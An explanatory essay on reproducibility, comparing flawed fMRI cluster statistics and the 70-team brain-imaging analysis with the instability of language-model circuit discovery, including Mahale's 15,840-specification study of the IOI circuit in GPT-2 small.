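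*False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) recounts how, a year later, headlines announced that a bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research. But fixing the bug lowered the error rate in the example by only three or four percentage points. Most of the excess came from the assumptions about smoothness, and checking that the code did what its programmers intended would not have revealed that problem.

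### From 40,000 papers to 3,500

*Cluster failure* originally said that its results cast doubt on the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies". This was roughly how many papers a database search for fMRI returned, whatever their methods. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols wrote that he regretted the number. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, saying the issue was one of interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

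Nichols then estimated how many papers had used a first threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one. Earlier surveys suggested that 80% of fMRI papers contain original data, that 59% of papers with data correct for multiple tests, that 79% of papers with a correction use cluster tests, and that 24% of papers with cluster tests use such a threshold. Multiplying these gives

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,580

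He called this a rough exercise. He estimated by the same method that about 13,000 papers had made no correction at all, and he thought readers should be especially sceptical of those.

Even for the 3,500 papers, the share of findings that are false can differ from the family-wise error rate of 30%. If each of 100 studies detects five real clusters, and 30 of the studies also report one false cluster, then 30 of the 530 reported clusters are false, or about 6%. The share would be much higher among studies that detect few real effects.

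Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017), in *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI using nonparametric control of the false discovery rate*, tried to find out which published clusters can be trusted. In scans of people doing real tasks, they checked which clusters from the standard method also passed a test that controls the false discovery rate without the faulty assumptions. Nearly all clusters found with a first threshold of 0.001 passed. With a first threshold of 0.01, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 passed consistently. Eklund and colleagues welcomed the analysis but warned that the cut-off would probably change with the software, the smoothing and the number of people.

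### The replies and the follow-up

The packages' maintainers accepted that the error rates were too high in some settings, but thought the paper overstated the problem. In a letter, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), Cox and colleagues objected to the paper's statement that false-positive rates reached "up to 70%". That figure came only from the Oulu scans analysed in FSL with 40 people in one group, 4 mm smoothing and a first threshold of 0.01. In their reply to the letters, Eklund and colleagues agreed that quoting the worst case had been too pessimistic and that the AFNI bug had only a minor effect.

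Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory behind SPM by pointing out that its formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only for high thresholds, so failure at low ones was unsurprising. When they repeated some of the analyses in SPM with a first threshold of 0.001 and voxels close to their original size, the error rates for comparisons between two groups were acceptable. The voxel size may matter, since Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, noted that Eklund and colleagues had used a default that resamples scans to 2 mm voxels, and that the results depend heavily on this setting.

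Flandin and Friston were right about the theory, but they knew it was unreliable at a threshold that thousands of papers had used. They acknowledged that researchers new to the field may not know about these issues. Brown and Behrmann (2017), in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, similarly complained that easy-to-use software hides how complicated the methods are.

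A permutation test makes no assumptions about smoothness. To compare two groups, the analyst shuffles people between them thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the unshuffled data counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of these. Because the shuffled scans contain the actual noise, with its long tail, this sets the minimum size correctly. In the 2016 study, the test kept the error rate close to 5% for all comparisons between two groups.

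The permutation test was less reliable for activity in a single group. With no second group to shuffle people into, the software instead flips the sign of randomly chosen people's results, which is valid only if errors are equally likely in both directions. Cox and colleagues pointed out that the test's error rate reached 40% in the worst case.

Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced this failure to the scans. The imaginary task sometimes happened to match signals from large veins, which lie in similar places in everyone's head, so false activity appeared across the group. After the team removed these artefacts and tested for both increases and decreases, the permutation test's error rate fell to about 5% at all three sites. For the Oulu scans, they first had to retrain the cleaning software on examples they labelled by hand. Cleaning did not fix FSL's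 standard cluster test, which still relied on the wrong assumptions.

Flandin and Friston had argued that giving everyone the same timing in the imaginary tasks was a mistake, because any shared fluctuation could look like a response. In the follow-up, Eklund and colleagues therefore compared two imaginary tasks with longer rests, one of which gave each person a different random schedule, but the error rates did not fall.

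Lowering the faulty test's intended error rate from 5% to 1% should have removed four-fifths of the false positives, but it removed only about 30%. The team now estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI publications had used a first threshold of 0.01 with the faulty method. They could not tell which of those findings were false, because most researchers had not archived their data.

### Why agreement between users was weak evidence

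Many of those researchers probably used 0.01 only because it was FSL's default. SPM's default was 0.001. *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (2014), a survey of 814 studies from 2010 and 2011, found that the software's default did more than anything else to determine which threshold a study used. In Nichols's breakdown of 480 of these studies, 44 of the 68 that used FSL had a first threshold of exactly 0.01, compared with 20 of the 298 that used SPM. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that only 23% of FSL studies from 2017 used 0.001 or stricter, compared with about 20% in the earlier survey, though many of the 2017 studies must have been under way before *Cluster failure* appeared.

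A faulty default shared by laboratories weakens replication even when each laboratory scans its own volunteers. Suppose again that there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, each about whether a task activates some part of the brain. With a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5%, one positive result makes a hypothesis 62% likely. If the real false positive rate is 30%, positive results from two laboratories make it only 42% likely, which is less than one positive result from a sound test would. A reader who believed the stated 5% rate would put the probability after two positive results at 96%.

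Agreement on a particular region is stronger evidence, since two chance clusters will seldom land in the same place, though the uneven spread of false clusters across the brain weakens it. Eklund and colleagues found them most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain, and least often in white matter. Two laboratories could therefore both report a cluster in the posterior cingulate when neither had found a real effect. Checking with a different package would not have helped much, because SPM, FSL and AFNI shared the assumptions about smoothness. To find the error, someone had to use a test without those assumptions or run the whole procedure on scans with no real effect.

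### Defaults in interpretability libraries

Interpretability analysts rely on shared defaults even more, because they often share a model and its transcoders as well as the code. For example, Neuronpedia mislabelled one feature "citation numbers", and everyone who opened that feature saw the same label.

The choice with the best-documented effect is how to ablate, or switch off, the rest of a model when measuring a circuit's faithfulness. Researchers may set the other components' activity to zero, hold it at its average over many prompts, or replace it with values from another prompt. Suppose the circuit needs input from an outside component whose activity is the same on every prompt. Setting that component to zero breaks the circuit and gives it a bad score, while holding it at its average keeps the circuit intact and gives it a good one.

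In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller and colleagues examined three published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification (IOI), and found that small, reasonable changes in the method often altered the scores significantly. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit therefore depends partly on their choice to use average values. The cluster error could be measured against the correct rate of 5%, but there is no correct faithfulness score that would show one of these methods to be wrong. The methods answer somewhat different questions, and a reader who sees only "faithfulness: 87%" can't tell which question was answered.

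Two years later, researchers still had no common standard. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) write in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that each paper's code has its own ablation method built in, so scores from different papers are not comparable. Changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery algorithms. Their library, CircuitKIT, puts thirteen of these algorithms behind one interface and can find and evaluate a circuit in four lines of code.

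A common library makes results comparable, but its defaults can also lead many users to make the same mistake, which was less likely when each paper had its own code. CircuitKIT reduces this risk by reporting several measures of a circuit instead of one faithfulness score, and by marking seven of its algorithms as validated only on GPT-2 and the IOI task.

Having thirteen algorithms gives limited protection against shared errors, because ten of them belong to one family. The three most thoroughly tested members of that family all use gradients to estimate a connection's importance, which relies on a linear approximation. Where the approximation is poor, all three could favour the same wrong connections, much as SPM and FSL could both report the same noise. Seth and colleagues also include algorithms that search or optimise without this approximation, so a user can get an independent check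 by comparing results across families.

The known problems in these libraries are milder than the cluster error. Mahale (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity* that one discovery option in Miller and colleagues' library stops with an error message, so it produces no false results. Neither Mahale nor Seth and colleagues describe a hidden fault that changed a large body of published findings, as the cluster error did. This is only mildly reassuring, because AFNI's bug went unnoticed for 15 years in one of the most widely used neuroimaging packages. Testing each library's default settings on networks with random weights would be the interpretability equivalent of scanning people at rest.

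If someone did find a serious fault in an interpretability tool, researchers could probably repair the damage more easily than in brain imaging. The corrected version of *Cluster failure* says that most of the problematic brain analyses can probably never be redone, because so few researchers kept and shared their data. The weights of GPT-2 and Gemma are public, so anyone can run the same prompts through them again. But to redo a published analysis, they would also need the original code, the library version and every setting, including defaults the analyst never looked at.

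## Seventy teams, one brain dataset

Even with sound software, analysts make many choices, and two careful people can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions. Finding out how often this happens requires many analysts to work on the same data and questions. In 2018 and 2019, 70 teams of brain imaging researchers did this.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices people make while collecting and analysing data, such as which observations to exclude. Often no option is clearly right. In about 30 psychology articles, they found researchers discarding responses under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds as "too fast". Each limit is defensible, so an analyst can pick the one that gives the best result and sincerely believe it was the right one.

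A simulation used random numbers to represent groups of 20 people. Because there was no real difference between the groups, every significant result was a false positive.

| Choice left open | False positive rate at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
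| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four choices were independent chances of a false positive, the combined rate would be about 36%. The actual rate is higher because the analyst can also combine the choices, for example by testing the second outcome measure with one condition dropped. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the rate was still 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. The Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). But the team had tested 34 students with three songs, recorded many other measures and checked the results after every ten or so people. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value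 was 0.33. A Bonferroni correction would not solve the problem, because nobody can say how many analyses a researcher might have tried.

In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) measured the same flexibility in fMRI. He used scans of 13 people who had to make a movement on some trials and hold it back on others. For each of ten analysis steps, he listed two to four options from the literature, which gave 6,912 combinations. He then applied five corrections for multiple tests to each combination, producing 34,560 maps of brain activity.

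Across these maps, 90.3% of the brain's voxels were significant at least once, but no voxel was significant in every map. The strictest correction method marked a median of 0.16% of the brain as active and the most lenient 12.8%, though researchers describe both simply as corrected at 5%. The original study's main conclusion still largely held. Part of the right inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers associate with stopping a movement, was active in 77% of the maps.

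Carp stressed that flexibility produces extra false positives only when researchers report their analyses selectively. He knew of no evidence that fMRI researchers did this, but he thought they could do it without noticing, for example by adjusting the settings until a result agreed with earlier studies. He also could not tell whether his 6,912 combinations resembled what laboratories do.

### Nine questions about gambling

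Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, left the analysis choices to the laboratories. They scanned 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. For half of them, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, and for the rest, both came from the same range. Earlier studies disagreed about whether possible losses reduce activity in the brain regions that respond to gains or increase activity in regions linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

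The organisers wrote nine hypotheses in advance and gave each team up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each. They asked the teams to work as they normally would and to correct for multiple tests across the whole brain, and no two teams used the same workflow. All but one of the 70 teams had published fMRI research. Team members signed an agreement not to discuss their results, so the answers were independent.

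The forecasts in the table are the final prices in two prediction markets, where people bet on the share of teams that would say yes. One market was for members of the teams and the other was for outside researchers.

| Hypothesis | Possible losses | Teams saying yes | Members' forecast | Outsiders' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Larger gains raise activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Half-size | 37.1% | 81% | 73% |
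| 2. The same | Full-size | 21.4% | 75% | 73% |
| 3. Larger gains raise activity in the ventral striatum | Half-size | 22.9% | 74% | 88% |
| 4. The same | Full-size | 32.9% | 79% | 88% |
| 5. Larger losses lower activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Half-size | 84.3% | 95% | 69% |
| 6. The same | Full-size | 32.9% | 81% | 69% |
| 7. Larger losses raise activity in the amygdala | Half-size | 5.7% | 7% | 56% |
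| 8. The same | Full-size | 5.7% | 27% | 58% |
| 9. The amygdala responds more to losses in the full-size group | Both | 5.7% | 19% | 48% |

On average, 20% of teams gave the minority answer, where 0% would be full agreement and 50% an even split. Two teams chosen at random would disagree about 30% of the time, and about 47% of the time on hypothesis 1. The teams had expected more agreement on hypothesis 1, giving a median rating of 7 out of 10 when asked how similar their answer would be to other teams' answers.

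The markets were also too optimistic. On average, 28% of teams said yes to a hypothesis, but the team members' market predicted 60% and the outsiders' market 69%. The members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly by how many teams said yes, probably because each member knew one team's results. The outsiders' ranking was not significantly related to the outcome. A reader of a single published analysis is more like the outsiders, and may well overestimate how many other laboratories would have found the same thing.

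### Which choices mattered

Teams with smoother statistical maps were more likely to say yes. This was the strongest link between method and answer, but the amount of smoothing that teams deliberately applied did not predict their answers. Other steps, such as how teams dealt with head movements, apparently also affected how smooth the maps were.

Teams that used the FSL software were also more likely to say yes than teams that used SPM, with an odds ratio of 6.69. If an SPM team had a 20% chance of saying yes, a comparable FSL team would have a 63% chance. Corrections that rely on assumptions about the noise produced more positive answers than those that do not, which is consistent with the faulty cluster tests. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues checked these links by resampling the teams, only the link with smoothness clearly held. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence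 that analysis choices matter than it does about which choices are responsible.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. On hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of the majority's. Four failed to separate the effect of a gain's size from general activity during the task, and two included other variables that changed the meaning of their main measure. The seventh didn't describe its model fully enough to identify the cause. After the project ended, three teams changed a total of five answers, all from yes to no. These errors are too few to explain the 26-to-44 split on hypothesis 1.

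### Similar maps, opposite answers

Each team submitted two maps per hypothesis, one with a statistic for every voxel and one with only the significant voxels. The maps of significant voxels had little in common across teams. The median Jaccard overlap between two teams' maps, which is the number of voxels active in both divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0 to 0.06 depending on the hypothesis.

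The full maps were much more alike. For hypothesis 1, 50 of the 64 usable maps formed a group with an average correlation of 0.67, yet only 38% of the teams in that group said yes. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critique of how researchers interpret fMRI, argues that asking for a yes or no caused some of the disagreement.

Suppose five teams estimate how strongly a brain region responds to gains, and get 0.33, 0.32, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.10. Dividing by the standard error gives z-scores of 3.3, 3.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. If the threshold is 3.1, two teams report that the region responds to gains and three report no significant response. Their conclusions contradict each other even though the highest and lowest estimates differ by only half a standard error.

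The example also shows why pooling can give a clearer answer than a vote. If n z-scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With five teams and a ρ of 0.7, the variance of the average z-score is 0.76, and its square root is 0.87. Dividing the average z-score of 3.04 by 0.87 gives 3.5, which passes the threshold even though most of the teams said no. An analyst who wrongly treated the five results as independent, when all five come from the same scans, would get 6.8, nearly twice as high.

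When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the real maps, allowing for the shared data, they found support for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. A majority of teams had said yes only to hypothesis 5. More teams had said yes to hypothesis 1 than to 2, 4 or 6, but the pooled maps did not support it. Counting positive and negative papers, as reviewers often do, would therefore have led to different conclusions from combining the estimates.

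The average correlation between pairs of teams' maps was only 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis. Correlation also ignores overall strength. If one team's values were all 20% lower than another's, the two maps would correlate perfectly, but fewer voxels in the weaker map would pass the threshold. This may partly explain why applying a common threshold and common region definitions did not remove the disagreement. Under one such rule, the teams were still split on hypothesis 1, with the share of positive results rising from 37% to 59%.

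### Agreement and truth

Nobody knows the right answers to the nine questions, so the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy. All seventy teams analyzed the same participants. If the 54 people in one group happened to respond unusually, every analysis would contain the same error, and pooling the results would not remove it. For the same reason, the share of teams that said yes to hypotheses 7 to 9, 5.7%, is not comparable to the usual 5% false positive rate, which describes results across many datasets rather than many analyses of one.

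Pooling also gives weight to bad analyses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reused the maps from 55 of the teams, notes that this kind of work assumes all the pipelines are correct. The seven reversed maps show that this assumption can be false.

With simulated data, researchers can know the correct answer in advance. In *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, many groups analysed the same simulated dataset for positron emission tomography, a scanning method that uses radioactive tracers. Their options were more limited than in a real study, but their choice of methods could still change the findings.

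Researchers' experience may also affect their results. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports such an effect for fNIRS, a method that measures brain activity with light. Almost all of the 70 fMRI teams were experienced, so we can learn little from their results about what would happen if thousands of beginners analysed the same scans.

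### Honest variation and selective reporting

The teams had little reason to look for positive results, because they had to answer all nine questions and became co-authors whatever they found. So their disagreement was mostly honest variation between analysts. This variation is harmful when a reader sees only one answer, because the uncertainty reported for a single analysis leaves it out. In many voxels, it was several times as large as the variation expected between datasets.

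An analyst who tries several workflows and reports only the one that succeeds does more damage. For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams had a workflow that gave a positive result. Someone who wanted to show that losses activate the amygdala and tried ten of the 70 workflows at random would have a 47% chance of finding one that gave that result, and a 75% chance with twenty. The published result would look the same as an honest one and would come from a workflow that a real laboratory uses.

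A circuit analyst with a small model can try ten settings in minutes, much less time than a laboratory needs to run ten fMRI workflows.

### The missing experiment in interpretability

There seems to be no comparable experiment in interpretability, where many human teams independently give yes-or-no answers about the same model. Mahale ran one circuit analysis under thousands of settings, but one person chose them, as in Carp's study.

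*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the closest organised exercise, a competition in which four teams submitted ten methods for finding circuits or locating variables inside language models. The organisers scored circuits by their faithfulness over a range of sizes. The results show which method scores best on a shared benchmark, but the teams did not have to say what mechanism they had found, so nobody could count how often they disagreed about the mechanism.

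There has been one accidental experiment with two teams, whose contradictory studies Lan and colleagues cite. Both teams studied small networks that had learned to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the product back into a permutation. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup for lists of five and six items and reached completely different conclusions. In their account, neurons sort permutations into sets whose members share a property, such as having item 4 in first place. Each neuron rules out some possible answers, and together they identify the right one.

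Stander and colleagues write that it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations differed. Their network had one hidden layer and perfect accuracy on its task, and they could describe it with a well-understood branch of mathematics. People analyzing a large language model have none of these advantages.

A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), found that both accounts had missed much of the networks' structure and combined them into a fuller one. It tested the new account by using it to prove guarantees about the networks' performance. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others did not fit the explanation. The first two teams' disagreement was therefore partly like that of the five invented teams, whose results were more alike than their conclusions. But pooling could not have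 resolved it, because verbal explanations cannot be averaged.

An experiment with 70 interpretability teams would need no scanner or volunteers. The organisers could also include one network with a mechanism they had built in and another with random weights. They would then know some of the right answers, so they could count how many teams were wrong as well as how many disagreed.

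## One language-model circuit under thousands of settings

In 2026, Mahale analysed the circuit behind indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small in many defensible ways and counted how often the conclusion changed. One person can do this, whereas nobody has yet asked seventy interpretability teams to analyse the same model. Most pairs of Mahale's analyses led to different statements about the model. This is more worrying if the statements contradict each other, which they may not, since a network can have more than one route to the same answer.

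### The published circuit and faster ways to search

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". First, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to steer the name mover heads away from "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit also has four other groups of heads. Two of them help to detect the repeat by another route. Backup name movers take over if someone removes the regular ones, and negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

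Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the names' scores, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on. At each step, they replaced the activity along chosen connections with activity from a sentence containing three unrelated names. When they tested the finished circuit, they held everything outside it at average values, because setting those parts to zero gave noisy results. They did not search the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The 26-head circuit therefore covers only attention's part of the computation.

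Automated methods speed up the search by scoring the connections between components, called edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the version of the graph that Mahale used, so exact patching would take about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a much cheaper approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass per prompt. The backward pass calculates the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes. For each value that an edge carries,

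estimated effect = (value on the altered prompt − value on the original prompt) × gradient

EAP adds up these estimates for each edge, averages them over the prompts and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. It fails if the gradient is zero, which happens with one popular measure of output, the KL divergence. This measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the unaltered model's. Before any alteration it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. EAP therefore needs a different measure, such as the gap between the model's scores for the two names.

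The approximation can also miss an important edge. Suppose the output equals an edge's activity up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activity is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, exact patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A refinement called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example the average is 0.5 and the activity changes by −2, so the estimate is −1, which matches exact patching.

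### New prompts and new methods

Méloux and colleagues (2026) measured how much circuits change with the prompts and the method. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on three tasks: IOI, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each model and task, they drew 100 datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset typically omitted about 37% of the prompts, and ran EAP-IG on each one. Averaged over models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, which means they share about 72% of their edges if they are the same size.

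Some of this variation remains even when effects are computed exactly. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two were equal, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean, so a strong edge should stay in the circuit. But edges near the cut-off have similar scores, so small errors can move them in or out of the circuit.

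Changing the method could have much larger effects. Méloux and colleagues analysed the instruction-tuned Llama model in seven ways on the same data and compared each circuit with the median circuit. On the year task, the lowest overlap was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three. On IOI, it was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that shared one.

The IOI figure is weak evidence that the model has several good circuits, because each of the two circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The two circuits for the year task disagreed with it on only about 20%, which makes their low overlap more interesting, although a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit could not have had an overlap above 0.36. Two of the seven methods found the same six edges for IOI but reported error rates of 69% and 82%, probably because they replaced the rest of the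 model's activity differently. Miller and colleagues had already found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to this choice.

Méloux and colleagues are cautious about what causes the instability. It could come partly from noisy estimates, which better methods or more prompts could reduce, but also from a failure of identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

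*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced CEAP, a newer method that has reduced some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activity, as if the activity changed equally at every step between the two prompts. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change at that step and adds the results. Suppose an edge's activity rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The output rises by 1.8, and CEAP gives the same score. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 1 and gives a score of 1.

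Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion weights. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each set to look for a circuit. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. Some of the instability in earlier circuits therefore came from the scoring method, not the models.

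CEAP did not remove the differences between sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in GPT-2 small's verb agreement task, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. In one test, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another sentence, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

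Méloux and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording, with an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing. The two results may be compatible, since averaging edge scores over a dataset can hide differences between individual sentences. If so, the circuit found by averaging may combine circuits that the model never uses together.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale asked whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The passages Mahale quotes do not require circuits, but a provider could offer one as evidence. Mahale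 argues that such a filing has value only if a second competent analyst, with the same system and tools, would file something compatible.

To test this, Mahale combined options for seven choices, all taken from published work:

- the discovery method
- the way to replace the activity of excluded edges
- the type of altered prompt
- the measure of performance
- the threshold a circuit must reach
- the wording of the prompts
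- the random sample of prompts

Mahale registered the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The plan contained 18,480 specifications. One discovery method failed to run, which left 15,840. No circuit reached the threshold in 8,279 of these (52%), and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model it mainly lies and how many components it contains. The table shows how often each of the nine statements occurred.

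| Main location | Few components | Moderate number | Many components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

If p is the share of specifications that give a particular statement, the chance that two random specifications give different statements is very nearly

1 − (sum of p² over all statements)

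The squared shares of the statements add up to 0.268, so the statements differ in 73.2% of pairs. The highest possible figure with nine statements is 88.9%. The two most common statements, early layers with many components and late layers with few, differ in both layer and number of components.

Standardising one choice would not solve the problem. If every analyst used the same measure of performance, 59.4% of pairs would still differ. Agreeing on how to replace excluded edges would lower that share only to 70.1%, and agreeing on the sample of prompts would hardly change it. Mahale proposes that a statement should be filed only if a large enough share of the defensible specifications produce it. The most lenient of the three standards Mahale considered was 80%, but only 41.1% of the specifications produced the most common statement.

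### The effect of circuit size

In the table, about 84% of the circuits with many components are mainly in early layers, while 74% of those with few are mainly in late layers. Much of the apparent conflict over location could therefore come from comparing large circuits with small ones. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the share of pairs that differed fell to 27.1%.

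This lower figure averages very different cases. With size kept in the statement, the average is almost the same (27.5%), and Mahale breaks it down by number of edges. Of the pairs of circuits with 10 edges, 45% differed, while none did at 5,000 or 10,000 edges. Agreement between such large circuits is not very informative, because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLP layers and also always give a single statement. The 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges probably account for most of the "early layers, many components" answers, which may therefore reflect how the program treats a circuit that includes nearly everything.

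The same problem affects Mahale's filing rule. If a provider could persuade a regulator that only circuits of 10,000 edges are defensible, analysts would agree completely, but the filing would contain very little information about how the model works. The rule measures whether analysts agree, so it needs a second test of whether their statement is informative.

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of equal size. Pairs of random circuits led to different statements 42.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% for discovered circuits, so the discovery methods do find something about the model. This advantage comes from the smaller circuits. At 10 edges, 73% of random pairs differed, compared with 45% of discovered pairs. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits were less consistent than the random ones, again because large random circuits connect to almost every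 component.

Differences in size also lower the overlap between circuits. The median pair in the grid shares 4% of its edges, but in about 18% of pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 10,000. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.001.

Discarding specifications left the sample unbalanced. Comprehensiveness, the performance measure based on how much the output degrades when the circuit is removed, lost 13 of its 3,960 specifications, while the other three measures each lost between 63% and 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the threshold rule in advance and disclosed the imbalance, but the 73.2% figure would probably be different in a balanced sample.

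The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. Larger models have more components for analysts to disagree about, but they might also have clearer circuits, so the result could change in either direction.

### Different edges, similar performance

If several sets of edges do the same job, analysts could find very different circuits without disagreeing about the mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found evidence of this in five Pythia models (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). In their main task, the model had to copy from a repeated sequence, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Searching three times per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

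The search method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37. In the smallest, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.79. A researcher who compared only the edges might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

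Tests of what the circuits do gave little support for that conclusion. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands almost as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the edges common to at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took a model's internal state at the final position for one band and inserted it into a run on another. In the larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time.

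They checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small networks with two separate mechanisms. After one cue, the network had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a memorised table. The circuits for the two mechanisms had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one gave no benefit on the other. A failure of the method is therefore unlikely to explain the similar performance across frequency bands.

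The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. They did not test whether different features inside the same components handle rare and common words.

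Mahale recognised that these results could explain the disagreement in the IOI grid, and tested whether the IOI circuits succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits gave the same verdict, both right or both wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Given how often each circuit was right, the circuits would agree about 59.7% of the time by chance, so kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

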